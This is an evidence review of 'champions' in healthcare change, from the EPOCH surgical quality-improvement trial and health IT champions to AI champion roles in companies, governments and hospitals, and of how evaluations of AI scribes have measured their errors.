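About 30,000 people a year have emergency abdominal surgery in Britain's National Health Service (NHS), often for a blocked or perforated bowel, and more than one in ten die within 30 days. The EPOCH trial tested a national programme to reduce these deaths. *Effectiveness of a national quality improvement programme to improve survival* (Peden, Stephens and colleagues, 2019) covers 93 hospitals and 15,873 eligible patients aged 40 or over.

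Each hospital named senior doctors from surgery, anaesthesia and critical care to lead the work locally. The researchers called them quality improvement leads, but their job fits the definition of a champion. They promoted a pathway of 37 recommended steps, from early decisions by a consultant (the most senior grade of doctor) to critical care after the operation.

EPOCH was a stepped-wedge trial. The researchers grouped the hospitals into 15 regions, and every five weeks another region started the programme.

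| Outcome | Usual care | Programme | Hazard ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Died within 90 days | 1,393 of 8,482 (16.4%) | 1,210 of 7,374 (16.4%) | 1.11 (0.96 to 1.28) |
| Died within 180 days | 1,698 of 8,482 (20.0%) | 1,440 of 7,374 (19.5%) | 1.12 (0.98 to 1.28) |
| Readmitted within 180 days | 1,618 of 7,969 (20.3%) | 1,242 of 6,723 (18.5%) | 0.87 (0.73 to 1.04) |

A hazard ratio above 1 means a higher rate of deaths under the programme. The ratio is 1.11, even though the same percentage died in both groups, because the analysis allowed for changes over time. The programme's patients mostly had their operations later, so if survival was improving anyway, they should have done better than the earlier patients, but they did not. The difference could easily be due to chance, so it is not evidence that the programme did harm.

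The trial can rule out a large benefit. The lower end of the interval, 0.96, corresponds to 4% fewer deaths, or about 7 fewer for every 1,000 operations. That would still save about 200 lives a year across the NHS, but the researchers had hoped for much more and had planned the trial to detect a fall in mortality from 25% to 22%.

Care itself changed only a little. These are nine of the ten measures that the researchers chose in advance:

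| Step in the pathway | Usual care | Programme |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of death documented before surgery | 55% | 66% |
| Fluids guided by measurements of blood flow | 47% | 59% |
| Blood lactate measured at the end of surgery | 54% | 60% |
| Patient in theatre within the target time | 75% | 79% |
| Critical care straight after surgery | 65% | 69% |
| Consultant anaesthetist in theatre | 76% | 79% |
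| Consultant surgeon in theatre | 85% | 88% |
| Decision to operate led by a consultant | 90% | 90% |
| Consultant reviewed the patient before surgery | 85% | 84% |

The tenth measure, the median wait between the decision to operate and arrival in the operating theatre, fell from 5.0 to 4.3 hours. The median gain among the other nine was about 4 points, compared with 11 in the Cochrane review of opinion leaders. Some of this gain may have happened anyway, because the figures do not allow for trends over time.

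A fall in deaths would have been surprising with changes this small. About 4 more patients in every 100 received critical care. Even if that care saved one in ten of them, it would prevent only 4 deaths per 1,000 operations, too few for the trial to detect. The largest gain was in documenting risk, which can prevent deaths only if doctors then treat the patient differently.

### What the local leads could and could not do

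Stephens, Peden and colleagues (2018), in *Improving care at scale*, studied what happened inside the hospitals and finished their analysis before anyone knew the trial's results. They recorded who attended meetings and sent the leads a questionnaire, which 77 of the 93 hospitals returned. They also drew on the work of researchers who observed staff in six hospitals for more than 200 hours and conducted 54 interviews.

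The leads did not need experience of improvement work. They received a day of training, a half-day follow-up meeting about three months later, online materials and advice by telephone or email. Each hospital got £3,700. None of the leads had paid time for the work or the meetings. Of the 93 hospitals, 89 sent at least one lead to the first meeting, but only 47 sent one to the second.

The training covered six ways of bringing about change:

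- a meeting with everyone involved in the patients' care
- a team drawn from several professions
- analysis of the hospital's own data
- charts of progress to show colleagues
- division of the pathway into manageable stages
- small trials of each change before wider use

Ten of the 77 hospitals used all six and another 23 used five. Forty-six had a formal team, 41 held the meeting, and 26 looked at their data at least every two months.

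Only 17 of the 77 hospitals tried to introduce the whole pathway. Of its 37 steps, 11 were a focus of improvement work in more than half of the hospitals, and a new national audit of emergency abdominal surgery already recorded eight of those 11. The leads may have chosen those eight because they had data on them or because they thought them important. Many also began with the steps that looked easiest. One consultant anaesthetist said the team had put off the recommendations on ventilation because they "didn't necessarily want to have the argument". Few teams had time to come back to the harder steps.

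Time was the most obvious shortage. The audit had started only a few months before the trial, and in many hospitals the person who entered its data was also leading the improvement work. By the end, about half the hospitals still had no system for collecting data as patients were treated, so someone had to fill in the records afterwards. An intensive care consultant said the trust running the hospital "hasn't given anyone any time for this".

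The leads also lacked authority, even though they were senior doctors. Hospitals needed their board's support to join, but only 15 of the 71 leads who answered a question about it described active support, such as paying for staff time or treating the project as a priority. The leads' influence also tended not to extend beyond their own specialty. Anaesthetists or critical care doctors contributed to 73 of the 77 questionnaires, and surgeons to only 17. Surgical leadership lasted throughout in three of the six hospitals that the observers visited. At one of the others, a research nurse said that the work had begun as an anaesthetic project, "but it is really a surgery thing".

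Existing good relationships with colleagues in other departments helped the leads most, and the programme could not supply these. Leads who had such relationships used them to get changes made, while the others had to spend their limited time building them. An enthusiast in any organisation would face the same problem if colleagues in other teams did not yet know or trust them.

EPOCH did not isolate the effect of the local leads, because each hospital got the leads, the training and the pathway as one programme. The small gains in care might have been smaller without the leads. Leads also learned their start date 12 weeks in advance, and the observers found that many had begun improving care long before. Both would make the programme look less effective than it was.

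The researchers do not quite agree on why survival did not improve. Stephens and colleagues think it unlikely that the pathway was at fault and emphasise that hospitals mostly did not carry it out. Peden and colleagues also blame the lack of time and resources, but they acknowledge that some of the recommendations, including critical care after surgery and consultant-led care, rested mainly on expert opinion. They also found no sign that the programme worked better in hospitals that had used it for longer, some of them for up to 80 weeks. This is weak evidence against the idea that the leads only needed more weeks, though extra weeks may not help much without paid time. Because so few hospitals tried the full pathway, the trial cannot show whether it would save lives.

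The full report, *A national quality improvement programme to improve survival after emergency abdominal surgery* (Peden, Stephens and colleagues, 2019), concludes that the programme is unlikely to be cost-effective at the usual thresholds, but might be if its effects are counted over patients' lifetimes.

### Why smaller studies had promised more

Before EPOCH, doctors had good reason to expect a benefit. In a British project called ELPQuiC, the risk of death fell by 39% after four hospitals introduced a bundle of five measures for the same kind of surgery (726 patients, risk ratio 0.61, 95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.84). Carol Peden, who led EPOCH's published report, had also taken part in ELPQuiC. A Danish hospital compared 600 patients treated under a new protocol with 600 earlier patients, and deaths within 30 days fell from 22% to 16%.

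Neither study had a concurrent control group, and EPOCH's planning figures show how misleading that can be. From national hospital records, the researchers expected 25% of patients to die within 90 days, but only 16.4% did under usual care. If they had skipped the trial, started the programme everywhere at once and compared the results with the expected 25%, they would have reported that it cut deaths by a third, which is close to what ELPQuiC reported. Part of the gap may reflect a real improvement in survival before the trial, and part may have arisen because the records did not identify the right patients, but the programme caused neither.

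Small studies are also more likely to attract attention when they happen to find a large effect. With 726 patients split evenly between the two periods, and about 16% of them dying, deaths would have to fall by about 5 percentage points, or a third, for the result to be statistically significant. A study of that size that finds a significant benefit will therefore nearly always report a large one, even if the true benefit is small.

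ELPQuiC's benefit may instead have been real but failed to spread to EPOCH's 93 hospitals because they had less time, weaker relationships and a longer list of changes to make. ELPQuiC asked for five changes, not 37, and Peden and colleagues think that the leaders in its four hospitals already worked well together. EPOCH cannot rule out this explanation, because it did not test the smaller bundle. But a hospital that appoints a few keen clinicians and gives them a day's training should expect something closer to EPOCH's result than to ELPQuiC's.

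Even a large programme can leave it unclear whether it caused an improvement. The Israeli programme covered every general intensive care unit in the country but had no comparison group. After EPOCH, 28 NHS hospitals took up a bundle of six measures and had more time to introduce it than the hospitals in EPOCH. They changed care more successfully and deaths fell, but Peden and colleagues note that nobody has confirmed that the project caused the fall.

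## Champions for health records and other digital tools

The champions in hospital safety programmes promoted steps that doctors already had reason to think would protect patients. A champion for an electronic health record promotes a tool whose benefit to patients depends on how well the software works, how the hospital sets it up and how staff use it. A clumsy system can also cause mistakes that staff did not make with paper records. In the formula that links adherence to harm, the benefit per use is therefore uncertain and the new harm may be large. Champions for AI tools face the same uncertainty, so champions for digital tools are their closest precedent in health care.

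### Twenty-three positive findings out of 27

Shea and Belden (2016), in *What is the extent of research on the characteristics, behaviors, and impacts*, looked for studies of people who helped their own organisation bring in health information technology. They searched up to September 2014 and kept 42 studies, on technologies such as telemedicine, electronic prescribing and handheld computers. Thirty-four of the 42 used the word champion, but only eight defined it. According to Santos and colleagues, 27 of the studies looked at the champion's impact and 23 of those found it positive. However, 24 of the 27 were qualitative.

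Case studies show how champions get things done. In a burn centre that Paré and colleagues studied, the medical director built alliances, bargained, appealed to higher authority and applied sanctions to get a new charting system into use, while nurse managers made the case for it to clinical staff. But case studies like this one and those in Miech's review cannot show what would have happened without a champion.

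Failed projects also tend to go unreported. Suppose that 180 hospitals bring in a new system with a champion's help, that 90 of the projects succeed and 90 fail, and that the champions make no difference. If researchers write up one in five of the successes and one in 30 of the failures, they publish 18 successes and 3 failures, and champions look effective in 86% of the published projects. The actual published figure is 23 of 27, or 85%. Nobody knows the true publication rates, so the champions may well have helped, but a count like this could arise even if they had not.

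Studies that cover several sites do find projects that failed despite having a champion. Shaw and colleagues studied change projects in primary care practices in Colorado. Shea and Belden list 11 champions or groups of champions from that study. Five had a positive effect, and four worked on projects that failed. Shea and Belden concluded that it is unclear how often digital projects fail despite having a champion, or whether every organisation needs one.

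### Wider use and deeper use

Santos and colleagues concluded that champions help whole organisations take up something new but have mixed effects on individual staff. That conclusion covers vaccination and depression care as well as software. A few studies give figures for digital tools alone. Hao and colleagues found that American physicians had about three times the odds of adopting a handheld record system if their group included an opinion leader. The health system had identified these leaders as early adopters, so their groups may already have been keener on technology. Sharkey and colleagues studied software for preventing pressure ulcers in 14 nursing homes, and the homes with an internal champion built it into more of their daily work (correlation 0.75). That correlation concerns changes in working practice, not how many residents had ulcers.

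*Factors For Information Technology Innovation Diffusion and Infusion in Health Sciences Organizations* (Ash, 1998) reports a survey sent to 1,335 people at 67 academic health centres. Ash distinguished how widely a technology was used (diffusion) from how deeply it was used (infusion), and email was one of the technologies. Santos and colleagues report that, across 65 of the centres, email had spread more widely at those that scored higher on a scale of championing (coefficient 0.34, p = 0.01), but staff there did not use it significantly more deeply (0.09, p = 0.52).

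This is what one would expect if champions can get people to start using a tool but have less influence over how they use it afterwards. But the evidence is weak. The p-values imply a margin of error of about 0.27 around each coefficient, so the true figure for depth could be as high as 0.36, and chance could explain the difference between breadth and depth. The championing scale was also unreliable, with an internal consistency of 0.43, when researchers usually want at least 0.70. An unreliable scale makes real links look weaker, but it would do so for both breadth and depth.

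The US government paid doctors and hospitals to show "meaningful use" of electronic records, a higher bar than having them. At first this meant meeting 19 objectives, such as keeping patients' medication lists up to date. *Quality improvement teams, super-users, and nurse champions* (Shea, Reiter and colleagues, 2016) compared 37 outpatient clinics, with 596 clinicians in total, in one North Carolina health system. The table shows how the odds that a clinician met the standard varied with how the clinic organised the work.

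| Clinic had | Odds ratio before adjustment (95% confidence interval) | Odds ratio after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| A nurse champion | 1.94 (0.93 to 4.08) | 0.99 (0.60 to 1.65) |
| A superuser | 2.18 (1.01 to 4.73) | 0.91 (0.43 to 1.92) |
| A quality improvement team | 0.59 (0.22 to 1.58) | 0.75 (0.39 to 1.45) |
| A quality improvement team that led the work | 3.92 (2.22 to 6.93) | 3.57 (1.83 to 6.96) |

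Clinics with a nurse champion or a superuser seemed to have about twice the odds of success. This advantage disappeared once the researchers adjusted for the other factors in the table, the clinic's specialty, and whether staff also had to look up information in other systems. If they had studied only superusers, they would have reported a significant benefit.

The study does not rule out a benefit from nurse champions. Almost 89% of the clinicians already met the standard, which left little room for improvement, and the confidence interval for the effect of nurse champions would put that rate anywhere from about 83% to 93%. Thirty-five of the 37 clinics had a physician champion, so the researchers could not test that role. They also asked only whether a clinic had a champion, so they had no information on what the champions did.

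The clearest result is that clinics did better when a quality improvement team led the work. Shea and colleagues point out that such teams set priorities, targets and deadlines, which a lone enthusiast usually cannot do. But this result too is only an association. The clinics also answered the survey in February 2013, two months after the researchers measured success, so some managers may have credited the team in hindsight.

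Sisodia, Dankers and colleagues (2020), in *Factors Associated With Increased Collection of Patient-Reported Outcomes*, found more evidence in favour of champions. A Massachusetts health system had begun asking patients to report their symptoms and quality of life, mostly on tablets in the waiting room. The researchers followed 205 clinics that chose to take part. They counted a clinic as having a champion if a doctor who worked there, other than the department's leader, took responsibility for how the programme performed. They measured the percentage of assigned questionnaires that patients completed.

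| Characteristic | Clinics with it | Difference in collection rate, in points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| More than half of clinicians trained | 99 | 19.6 higher (9.9 to 29.4) |
| Administrator used the monthly reports | 134 | 16.0 higher (6.6 to 25.5) |
| Clinic had collected questionnaires before | 118 | 12.5 higher (4.7 to 20.3) |
| Clinician champion | 64 | 11.2 higher (2.5 to 20.0) |
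| Insurers' payments at stake | 110 | 10.5 higher (2.0 to 18.9) |
| Department's leaders required it | 123 | 3.8 higher (6.2 lower to 13.8 higher) |

The champion's 11 points come on top of the other factors, which makes this better evidence than a simple comparison of clinics with and without a champion. The figure may be an underestimate, because if champions persuaded colleagues to attend the training, part of their effect would be counted in the row for training. It could also be an overestimate, because clinics where a doctor is willing to take responsibility may be those where the doctors already liked the idea.

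A completed questionnaire helps a patient only if somebody reads the answers and acts on them. Sisodia and colleagues cite earlier evidence that using such reports helped people with advanced cancer to live longer, but their own study did not follow what happened after the questionnaires were collected.

### Time, support and strain

How much a champion achieves must depend partly on having time for the job, and few digital champions seem to have much. *The role of champions in the implementation of technology in healthcare services* (Pettersen, Eide and Berg, 2024) reviewed 23 studies of health staff who promoted a new technology and helped colleagues use it. The studies used 20 different names for the role, and only three were mainly about it. Of the 23 studies, one reported extra pay for the champions, one reported dedicated time, and four reported that the champions had received training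 themselves. Most of the others did not mention pay, time or training, so some champions may have had unreported support.

Champions found the work more demanding than they had expected, partly because colleagues asked so many questions. Relying on one or two people was also risky. Two of the rollouts were never completed because champions left or moved to other work. In one of them, a four-week trial of an electronic bedside chart in an Australian hospital, six of the eight trained superusers moved off the ward during the trial.

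One American health system avoided taking experienced staff away from patients by hiring 150 newly qualified nurses as superusers for its electronic record. Bullard found that this reduced labour costs by 31.8%. Colleagues were sceptical at first but later satisfied. Newly qualified nurses can evidently teach people how to operate the system, but they may be less able to recognise when its output makes no clinical sense.

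Pettersen, Eide and Berg (2025), in *The self-perceived role of tech champions in municipal healthcare services*, asked eight champions in three Norwegian municipalities what they did. Six were nurses, one was a physiotherapist and one was an occupational therapist. They looked after technologies such as medicine dispensers, sensors in patients' homes, electronic records and medicine cabinets, often several at once. None had a job description or extra pay, and only one had dedicated time. The supplier was often the first to ask for a champion. Managers had chosen the technology before the champions became involved.

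The champions saw promoting the technology as their main task. They motivated and taught colleagues, solved problems and dealt with suppliers, all on top of caring for patients. Some colleagues were so frustrated with the technology that they almost shouted at the champions. The champions were sometimes unsure whether they represented the staff, the management or the supplier. A nurse who championed an electronic record said it was "not always easy to defend management's decisions". The nurse agreed with many of the complaints but thought joining in would only make the mood worse.

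Eight interviews cannot show how common this is. Managers also forwarded the invitations, so the most disillusioned champions may never have heard about the study. But the interviews reveal a conflict that a yes-or-no survey question would miss.

### Who notices when the system goes wrong

The nurse's decision to keep quiet matters for safety because champions and superusers are often the first to hear that a system is not working. Yuan and colleagues spent 115 hours observing staff on two hospital units during the rollout of a new electronic record. On both units, superusers reported faults to people who could fix them. One took colleagues' unanswered questions to a meeting of several departments, hoping to get answers faster than through the official support system.

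Yet Yuan and colleagues also list "spreading negative opinions about the EHR" (electronic health record) among the behaviours that hindered the rollout. That makes sense if the aim is to get everyone using the system, but some complaints are accurate, and superusers who learn to sound positive may pass on fewer of them.

The superusers on the geriatrics unit had volunteered. They presented the system more positively than the appointed superusers on the cardiology unit, offered help without being asked, and explained the reasons behind each step. Ratings of the system's ease of use then improved more among geriatrics staff (p = 0.03, with 43 staff surveyed). With only one unit of each kind, the difference could equally come from the managers or the type of ward. Staff may also find a system easy to use because they are skipping important steps.

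The nurse who complained about superusers' workarounds worked on the cardiology unit, where managers had chosen superusers for their skill with technology. The nurse blamed that skill, saying the superusers were young and good enough with computers to invent shortcuts. Because the complaint came from a colleague, an organisation that relied on its superusers to report errors might never have heard of the problem.

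Exhaustion also made some superusers impatient, and the same nurse described avoiding one who had become irritable. Colleagues who stop asking questions are also likely to stop mentioning faults.

Technology champions elsewhere have noticed errors too. Gui and colleagues questioned 45 American physician champions, who reported design errors in their new record systems after the systems came into use, as well as too little training and support. In Norway, a nurse who championed a medicine cabinet could tell from its sound that somebody had put a drawer in wrongly. When staff did not report deviations from the correct procedure, as they were supposed to, the nurse found them in the computer system, which took longer. This is useful safety work, but it depended on one nurse's experience and spare moments. Novak and colleagues studied clinicians who helped to fit a barcode system for giving medicines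 into the work of an American hospital group, and concluded that such clinicians can make the system safer if the institution supports them.

Whether colleagues bring their concerns to a champion depends on how they see the role. The 2024 review includes a study of electronic prescribing and automated medicine storage in Irish hospitals, in which some staff saw the champions as uncritical promoters and felt forced to use the technology. By contrast, in a Norwegian study of wireless call systems in care homes, 82% of care staff felt confident giving feedback to their manager or a superuser.

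### Has anyone measured patient harm?

None of the studies in these three reviews shows whether a digital champion made patients safer or less safe. Shea and Belden sorted the effects that researchers had examined into three groups, covering the rollout, use or overall success, and the organisation's general capacity to innovate, but not harm to patients. Santos and colleagues found six studies of patient outcomes, all about clinical practices or the organisation of care rather than digital tools.

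Two studies come close to the safety question in their titles or aims. Poe and colleagues tested nurse coaches in a project on the "safe use of information technology", but they measured the satisfaction and confidence of the nurses being coached. Confident users may be using the technology safely, or they may have stopped checking it. Rea and colleagues wanted to know whether a mobile quality-improvement tool changed the rate of catheter infections. Fourteen nurse champions used the tool, so the study tested the software, not the champions.

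The best evidence on patients comes from trials of software that also used champions, such as the pressure-ulcer software in Belgian nursing homes and the AI tool at Penda Health. In both trials, care improved more clearly than patients' health. The champions' effect can't be separated from that of the rest of the intervention in either trial, so we can't tell whether the champions prevented or caused any harm.

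## What AI champions are asked to do in companies, governments and hospitals

In hospitals, champions for digital tools mainly promoted a system and taught colleagues to use it, and some also noticed faults. Organisations that appoint AI champions give them a similar mix of work. OpenAI and the Australian and UK governments have published descriptions of the role, and most of the duties they list concern promotion.

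Two other kinds of duty matter more for safety. One is teaching colleagues when to check an AI system's output and what not to use it for. The other is looking for errors and incidents and reporting them to someone who can act on them.

### OpenAI's leaders and activators

OpenAI's *The AI Champion role* (2025, revised June 2026) describes champions as people who turn individual experiments with AI into methods that whole teams can repeat. OpenAI sells AI tools, so it benefits when champions spread them.

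OpenAI distinguishes two kinds of champion, leaders and activators. Leaders guide adoption across an organisation by setting priorities, planning launches with the legal and security departments, explaining which uses the organisation has approved, and winning the backing of senior executives. Activators work inside a single team. They build AI into existing tasks, show colleagues examples and track signs of benefit such as time saved.

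Teaching safe use is part of the job. OpenAI wants champions to explain both what worked and what did not, and to make clear that people still have to review and verify what AI produces. In one example, a process for summarising notes ends with a person reviewing the summary before sharing it. OpenAI treats regular review habits among colleagues as a sign that a champion is doing well.

Reporting failures is a much smaller part of the role. *Build and grow a network of local AI Activators* (2025), OpenAI's guide to starting with three to five activators, suggests that they pass on problems such as inconsistent quality, missing data and uncertainty about safe use. A complaint about inconsistent quality could well reveal a dangerous error. But neither OpenAI guide lists looking for errors, recording incidents or stopping a faulty process among a champion's duties, and OpenAI does not expect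 activators to take charge of governance across the organisation.

OpenAI suggests judging a network's progress by counting things like active members, the workflows they share, and how many of those workflows another team has tested. These numbers can rise while errors spread. Suppose an activator builds a process for summarising contracts that omits an important clause from one summary in 50, and five other teams adopt it. The counts go up, but six teams now miss the same kind of clause. OpenAI wants people to test a workflow before they share it, but someone who tests this one on 10 contracts, and checks every summary perfectly, still has an 82% chance of seeing no error (0.98 to the power of 10).

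### Champions in the Australian and UK governments

The GovAI Champions Network is for staff of the Australian Public Service who support AI adoption in their agencies. GovAI wants people who are "passionate about AI", enjoy helping their peers, can spare two hours a week and are willing to give honest feedback. Members meet monthly to compare experiences and share templates. Some also help their agencies take part in trials of GovAI Chat, an AI chat app for public servants.

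Of the duties in this list, giving honest feedback comes closest to a safety duty, but GovAI does not say what the feedback should cover. People other than champions do more of the safety work. GovAI runs the chat trials partly to learn about the app's limitations and real-world risks, and it lets staff enter only public information and information classified as OFFICIAL. It tells prospective participants that anyone in the trial, champion or not, can rate an answer, report a fault or fill in a feedback form. According to the Department of Finance's *GovAI Chat alpha trial now open*, staff remain responsible for their own decisions and outputs. A reporting channel open to everyone may well catch more failures than a few champions would, but only if ordinary users notice them.

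In Britain, the AI Engineering Lab helps public-sector software teams adopt AI coding tools. The Government Digital Service introduced it in January 2026 in *Join AI Engineering Lab and help shape the future of digital government* (2026). The previous year, more than 1,000 technical staff from 50 departments and agencies had tried two coding assistants, Microsoft's GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini Code Assist. *Cross-government AI trial finds daily 56-minute time-saving per official* (Markson, 2025) reported the main result, a saving of almost an hour per person per day. That figure does not show whether the code had more or fewer faults.

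Champions for the coding tools spend about two to four hours a month on the role. The AI Engineering Lab's *Champions* gives them these tasks:

- using the tools well and where colleagues can see it
- supporting colleagues who are learning, including those who resist change
- connecting people with training and other resources
- collecting evidence of impact and challenges
- helping to make the case for continued use

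The last two tasks are hard to combine. A champion who has to build a case for the tools has a reason to look harder for evidence in their favour, and colleagues who know this may keep their doubts to themselves. The AI Engineering Lab's *How to adopt AI tools* says that the lab's champions "will drive adoption".

The AI Engineering Lab's change-management method, REACH, teaches champions to welcome resistance and find out what lies behind it. However, the lab's *Change management* gives the purpose as helping teams to "comfortably move beyond resistance". That is the right aim if a programmer merely lacks confidence. If the programmer is resisting because the tool suggests insecure code, the champion should pass this on as a safety report. The programme has a place for such reports, since the Government Digital Service wants users to help decide where AI should not be used. The lab does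 not ask champions to look for faults, perhaps because software teams usually review and test code before they release it.

### Champions with governance duties

Some AI governance templates give champions a different job. The AI Council Toolkit's *Champion Networks* is for organisations where a central council approves uses of AI. Champions work in ordinary teams and spend two to four hours a week on the role. They answer colleagues' questions about the rules, help them assess the risks of a proposed use, and flag near-misses and other concerns early. They can approve low-risk uses and either approve or escalate medium-risk ones, but they send high-risk uses to the council.

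The model borrows from software security, where OWASP, an organisation that publishes security guidance, recommends that every development team have a trained security champion with dedicated time for the role. The comparison is inexact because a security champion's job is to promote caution and find weaknesses, which may appeal less to somebody who volunteers out of enthusiasm for AI. The toolkit nevertheless favours volunteers over appointees because champions need genuine interest. It cites Microsoft and IBM as companies that use champions in AI governance but gives no results from either.

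Trust Atlas' *Departmental AI Champions Charter*, another template, allots champions 4.5 to 7 hours a month for the role, including 2 to 4 hours for answering colleagues' questions and half an hour to an hour for reporting and escalation.

That leaves very little time for finding failures. A champion who used the whole reporting allowance to check AI outputs, at five minutes each, could check 6 to 12 a month, or 72 to 144 a year. If the champion found no errors in a year, the true error rate could still be as high as about 4% with 72 checks, or 2% with 144 (a common rule of thumb divides 3 by the number of checks). In a department that used the tool 10,000 times a year, 4% would mean 400 errors. Champions with this allowance will therefore mostly hear about failures that colleagues have already noticed.

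The table compares these roles with that of the peer champions at Penda Health, the Kenyan clinic network that introduced an AI decision aid.

| Champion | Time | Promoting use | Teaching safe use | Finding and reporting failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI leader | Not stated | Sets priorities, plans launches, removes obstacles | Explains approved uses, organises training | None listed |
| OpenAI activator | Agreed locally | Builds and shares workflows, helps colleagues start | Shows where people must check the output | Passes on inconsistent quality and doubts about safe use |
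| GovAI | 2 hours a week | Supports adoption, helps peers | None listed | "Honest feedback", subject not specified |
| AI Engineering Lab | 2–4 hours a month | Supports reluctant colleagues, makes the case for continued use | Models good practice, points to training | Collects evidence of challenges |
| Penda Health (Korom and colleagues) | Not stated | Shares own experience, coaches colleagues weekly | Explains the tool's strengths and limitations | None listed |
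| Trust Atlas | 4.5–7 hours a month | Helps colleagues start with approved tools (optional) | Answers questions, runs guidance sessions (optional) | Reports and escalates problems |
| AI Council Toolkit | 2–4 hours a week | None listed | Explains rules and lessons learned | Flags near-misses, escalates risky uses |

Every champion role in a real programme includes promoting AI, and none includes a duty to look for errors. The failures column is empty for OpenAI's leaders and Penda's champions, and the safe-use column is empty for GovAI. Only the two templates clearly require champions to report problems, and neither describes an organisation that has tried this. Other people may do this work where a cell is empty, since Penda has a clinical quality team and GovAI collects reports from all users. An organisation that copied one of these roles would need to give the work to somebody else.

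### Choosing the enthusiasts

Employers tend to choose champions for their ability to win colleagues over. Executives told Carrier Management (2025), an insurance trade publication, that "ambassadors" or "champions" help with staff who mistrust AI or take no interest in it. One said that hearing from a peer who works 30% faster is very different from hearing an executive say that AI matters. This is plausible and fits the trials of opinion leaders, in which respected colleagues changed what doctors did. But the peer is talking about speed, and colleagues may be just as ready to believe a claim that leaves out the errors.

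Some interviewees in *Making Sense of AI Limitations* (2025), a study of organisations adopting AI, looked for champions who already understood AI and were open to technology. The researchers labelled one theme "avoiding change-resistant individuals as champions". Employees who dislike a tool would make poor champions for it, but if the champion is also the person who hears about problems, this approach excludes some of the people quickest to see them.

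Zhang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Receptiveness of physicians towards artificial intelligence-driven drug prescription*, surveyed 2,708 physicians in 14 Chinese provinces about AI that prescribes drugs. They used the answers to sort the physicians into "optimists" and "pragmatists". Heavy users of medical AI had about three times the odds of being optimists (odds ratio 2.98, 95% confidence interval 2.53 to 3.51). A hospital that recruits its keenest users as champions would therefore probably get more optimists.

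Optimists were less likely than pragmatists to insist that the AI explain the reasons for its prescriptions (12.6% against 21.5%), but 57.1% of them wanted to understand how the system turns patient data into a recommendation. The division between the two groups is also not clear-cut. Optimists made up 50% of the sample, but when the researchers repeated the sorting on 1,000 random resamples, the optimists' share averaged 64.5%, with a standard deviation of 16 percentage points. So the survey gives a reason to include some sceptics among an organisation's champions, but not a strong one.

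### What doctors want from champions, and what champions can manage

In the same survey, 58.2% of the physicians chose local champions as something a hospital needs for a successful move to AI prescribing. Slightly fewer chose the support of hospital leaders (55.3%) or internal guidance (54.7%), and far fewer chose a task force from several disciplines to lead the planning (32.8%).

The question was about making the change succeed, so the answers show that physicians expect champions to help with adoption. When Zhang and colleagues asked separately about governance of the AI itself, 54.2% of physicians wanted a trustworthy way of monitoring its quality, bias and safety. The survey does not show whether they would want a champion to do the monitoring. When physicians ranked five features of a prescribing system, governance came fourth, well behind convenience and proven efficacy.

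In European hospitals, champions often take on more than they can manage. *Requirements and key factors for the successful implementation of AI* (Goerss, Byskov and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 55 people, including clinicians, managers, IT staff and AI developers, in Denmark, Sweden, Germany and Poland between November 2023 and April 2024. One motivated person, usually a physician, often drove the purchase of an AI system but lacked the time, technical expertise or knowledge of procedures to see it through, so projects depended on favours from colleagues, especially in the IT department. Staff turnover made this worse, because junior physicians on temporary contracts took their knowledge with them when they left.

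A physician champion can still make a purchase safer. Goerss and colleagues found more attention to medical quality and patient safety when clinicians started the process, and more attention to efficiency and cost when managers did. But problems can arise after the purchase. Goerss and colleagues argue that current certification rules suit AI poorly, so users have to do much of the quality control, yet many physicians think that the hospital or manufacturer has already done it. They call this a "dangerous gap in responsibility". One radiologist, for example, assumed that somebody responsible had checked every program on the desktop, and said "I don't have time to check it". A champion does not close this gap if the job ends once colleagues are using the system.

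The interviewees also had doubts about who takes part. One company's managing director said that invitations to discuss AI tend to attract head physicians and researchers, who have the time, but that developers also need to hear from people who would use the tool every day, such as emergency room staff. A hospital that recruits champions at such meetings could end up with people who know a lot about AI but less about the conditions in which their colleagues will use it.

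Goerss and colleagues recommend written procedures, clearly assigned responsibilities and a clinician responsible for IT in each department, preferably a senior physician. They also favour central innovation offices, which some Danish and Swedish hospitals already have. These suggestions come from people recruited by word of mouth. The formal analysis covered only the 16 interviews and group discussions in Rostock, which the other sites then checked against their own. The study therefore gives better evidence of the problem than of whether the proposed solutions work.

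Planners outside Europe have also sought AI enthusiasts. In *Evidence-based action plan for integrating artificial intelligence in an academic medical centre*, Jafri, Majid and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 senior staff at the Aga Khan University in Karachi, held a workshop and drew up a plan with 20 components. Interviewees called for AI advocates and enthusiasts, but also worried about overreliance and about tracing wrong clinical decisions back to their source. The hospital has not yet tried the plan.

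### What evaluations of hospital AI have measured

AI scribes listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note, which the doctor is supposed to check before signing. They are now among the most widely studied AI tools in medicine, and most of the evidence is about time. *Beyond Time Saved* cites a review of 23 studies. Across the 14 that the reviewers pooled, documentation workload fell by 0.71 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.49 to 0.93), a moderate effect, but the results varied widely and most of the studies were of low quality.

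Hospitals have also measured uptake on a large scale. *Enterprise-wide simultaneous deployment of ambient scribe technology* describes an American health system that gave the technology to thousands of clinicians on a single day and recorded how many used it, the technical help they needed and their opinions of it. These measures do not show how often a wrong note reached a patient's record.

Errors are harder to study because someone has to compare each note with what happened in the room. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* describes a two-month pilot in which 31 physicians rated 356 of the 7,545 notes the scribe drafted, or about 11 each. They looked for wrongly included material, omissions, invented content and bias, and scored each error from 0 to 5 for the harm it might cause if nobody corrected it. A champion could ask colleagues to rate notes in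 the same way, which would produce comparable reports and be more useful than general feedback.

The clinicians in *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* audited a random selection of their own notes. The scribe occasionally invented or omitted things, but they considered it safe as long as they read every note before submitting it. However, a doctor who overlooked an omission when signing a note may overlook it again when auditing it.

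*Ambient AI in primary care* suggests that doctors can like an AI scribe and still see it make mistakes. Of the 141 British general practitioners using one in an August 2025 survey, 80% said it saved time on documentation and 55% thought its notes were better than standard ones. Yet 45 (32%) reported errors often or always, and 20 of those described errors with significant or critical implications. Users reported errors most often when several people were talking, when the patient's history was complicated, or when the consultation was not in English. A champion who taught colleagues to take extra care in those situations would do more for safety than one who only showed them how much time they could save. The figures are doctors' own estimates, though, so they leave out errors that nobody noticed.

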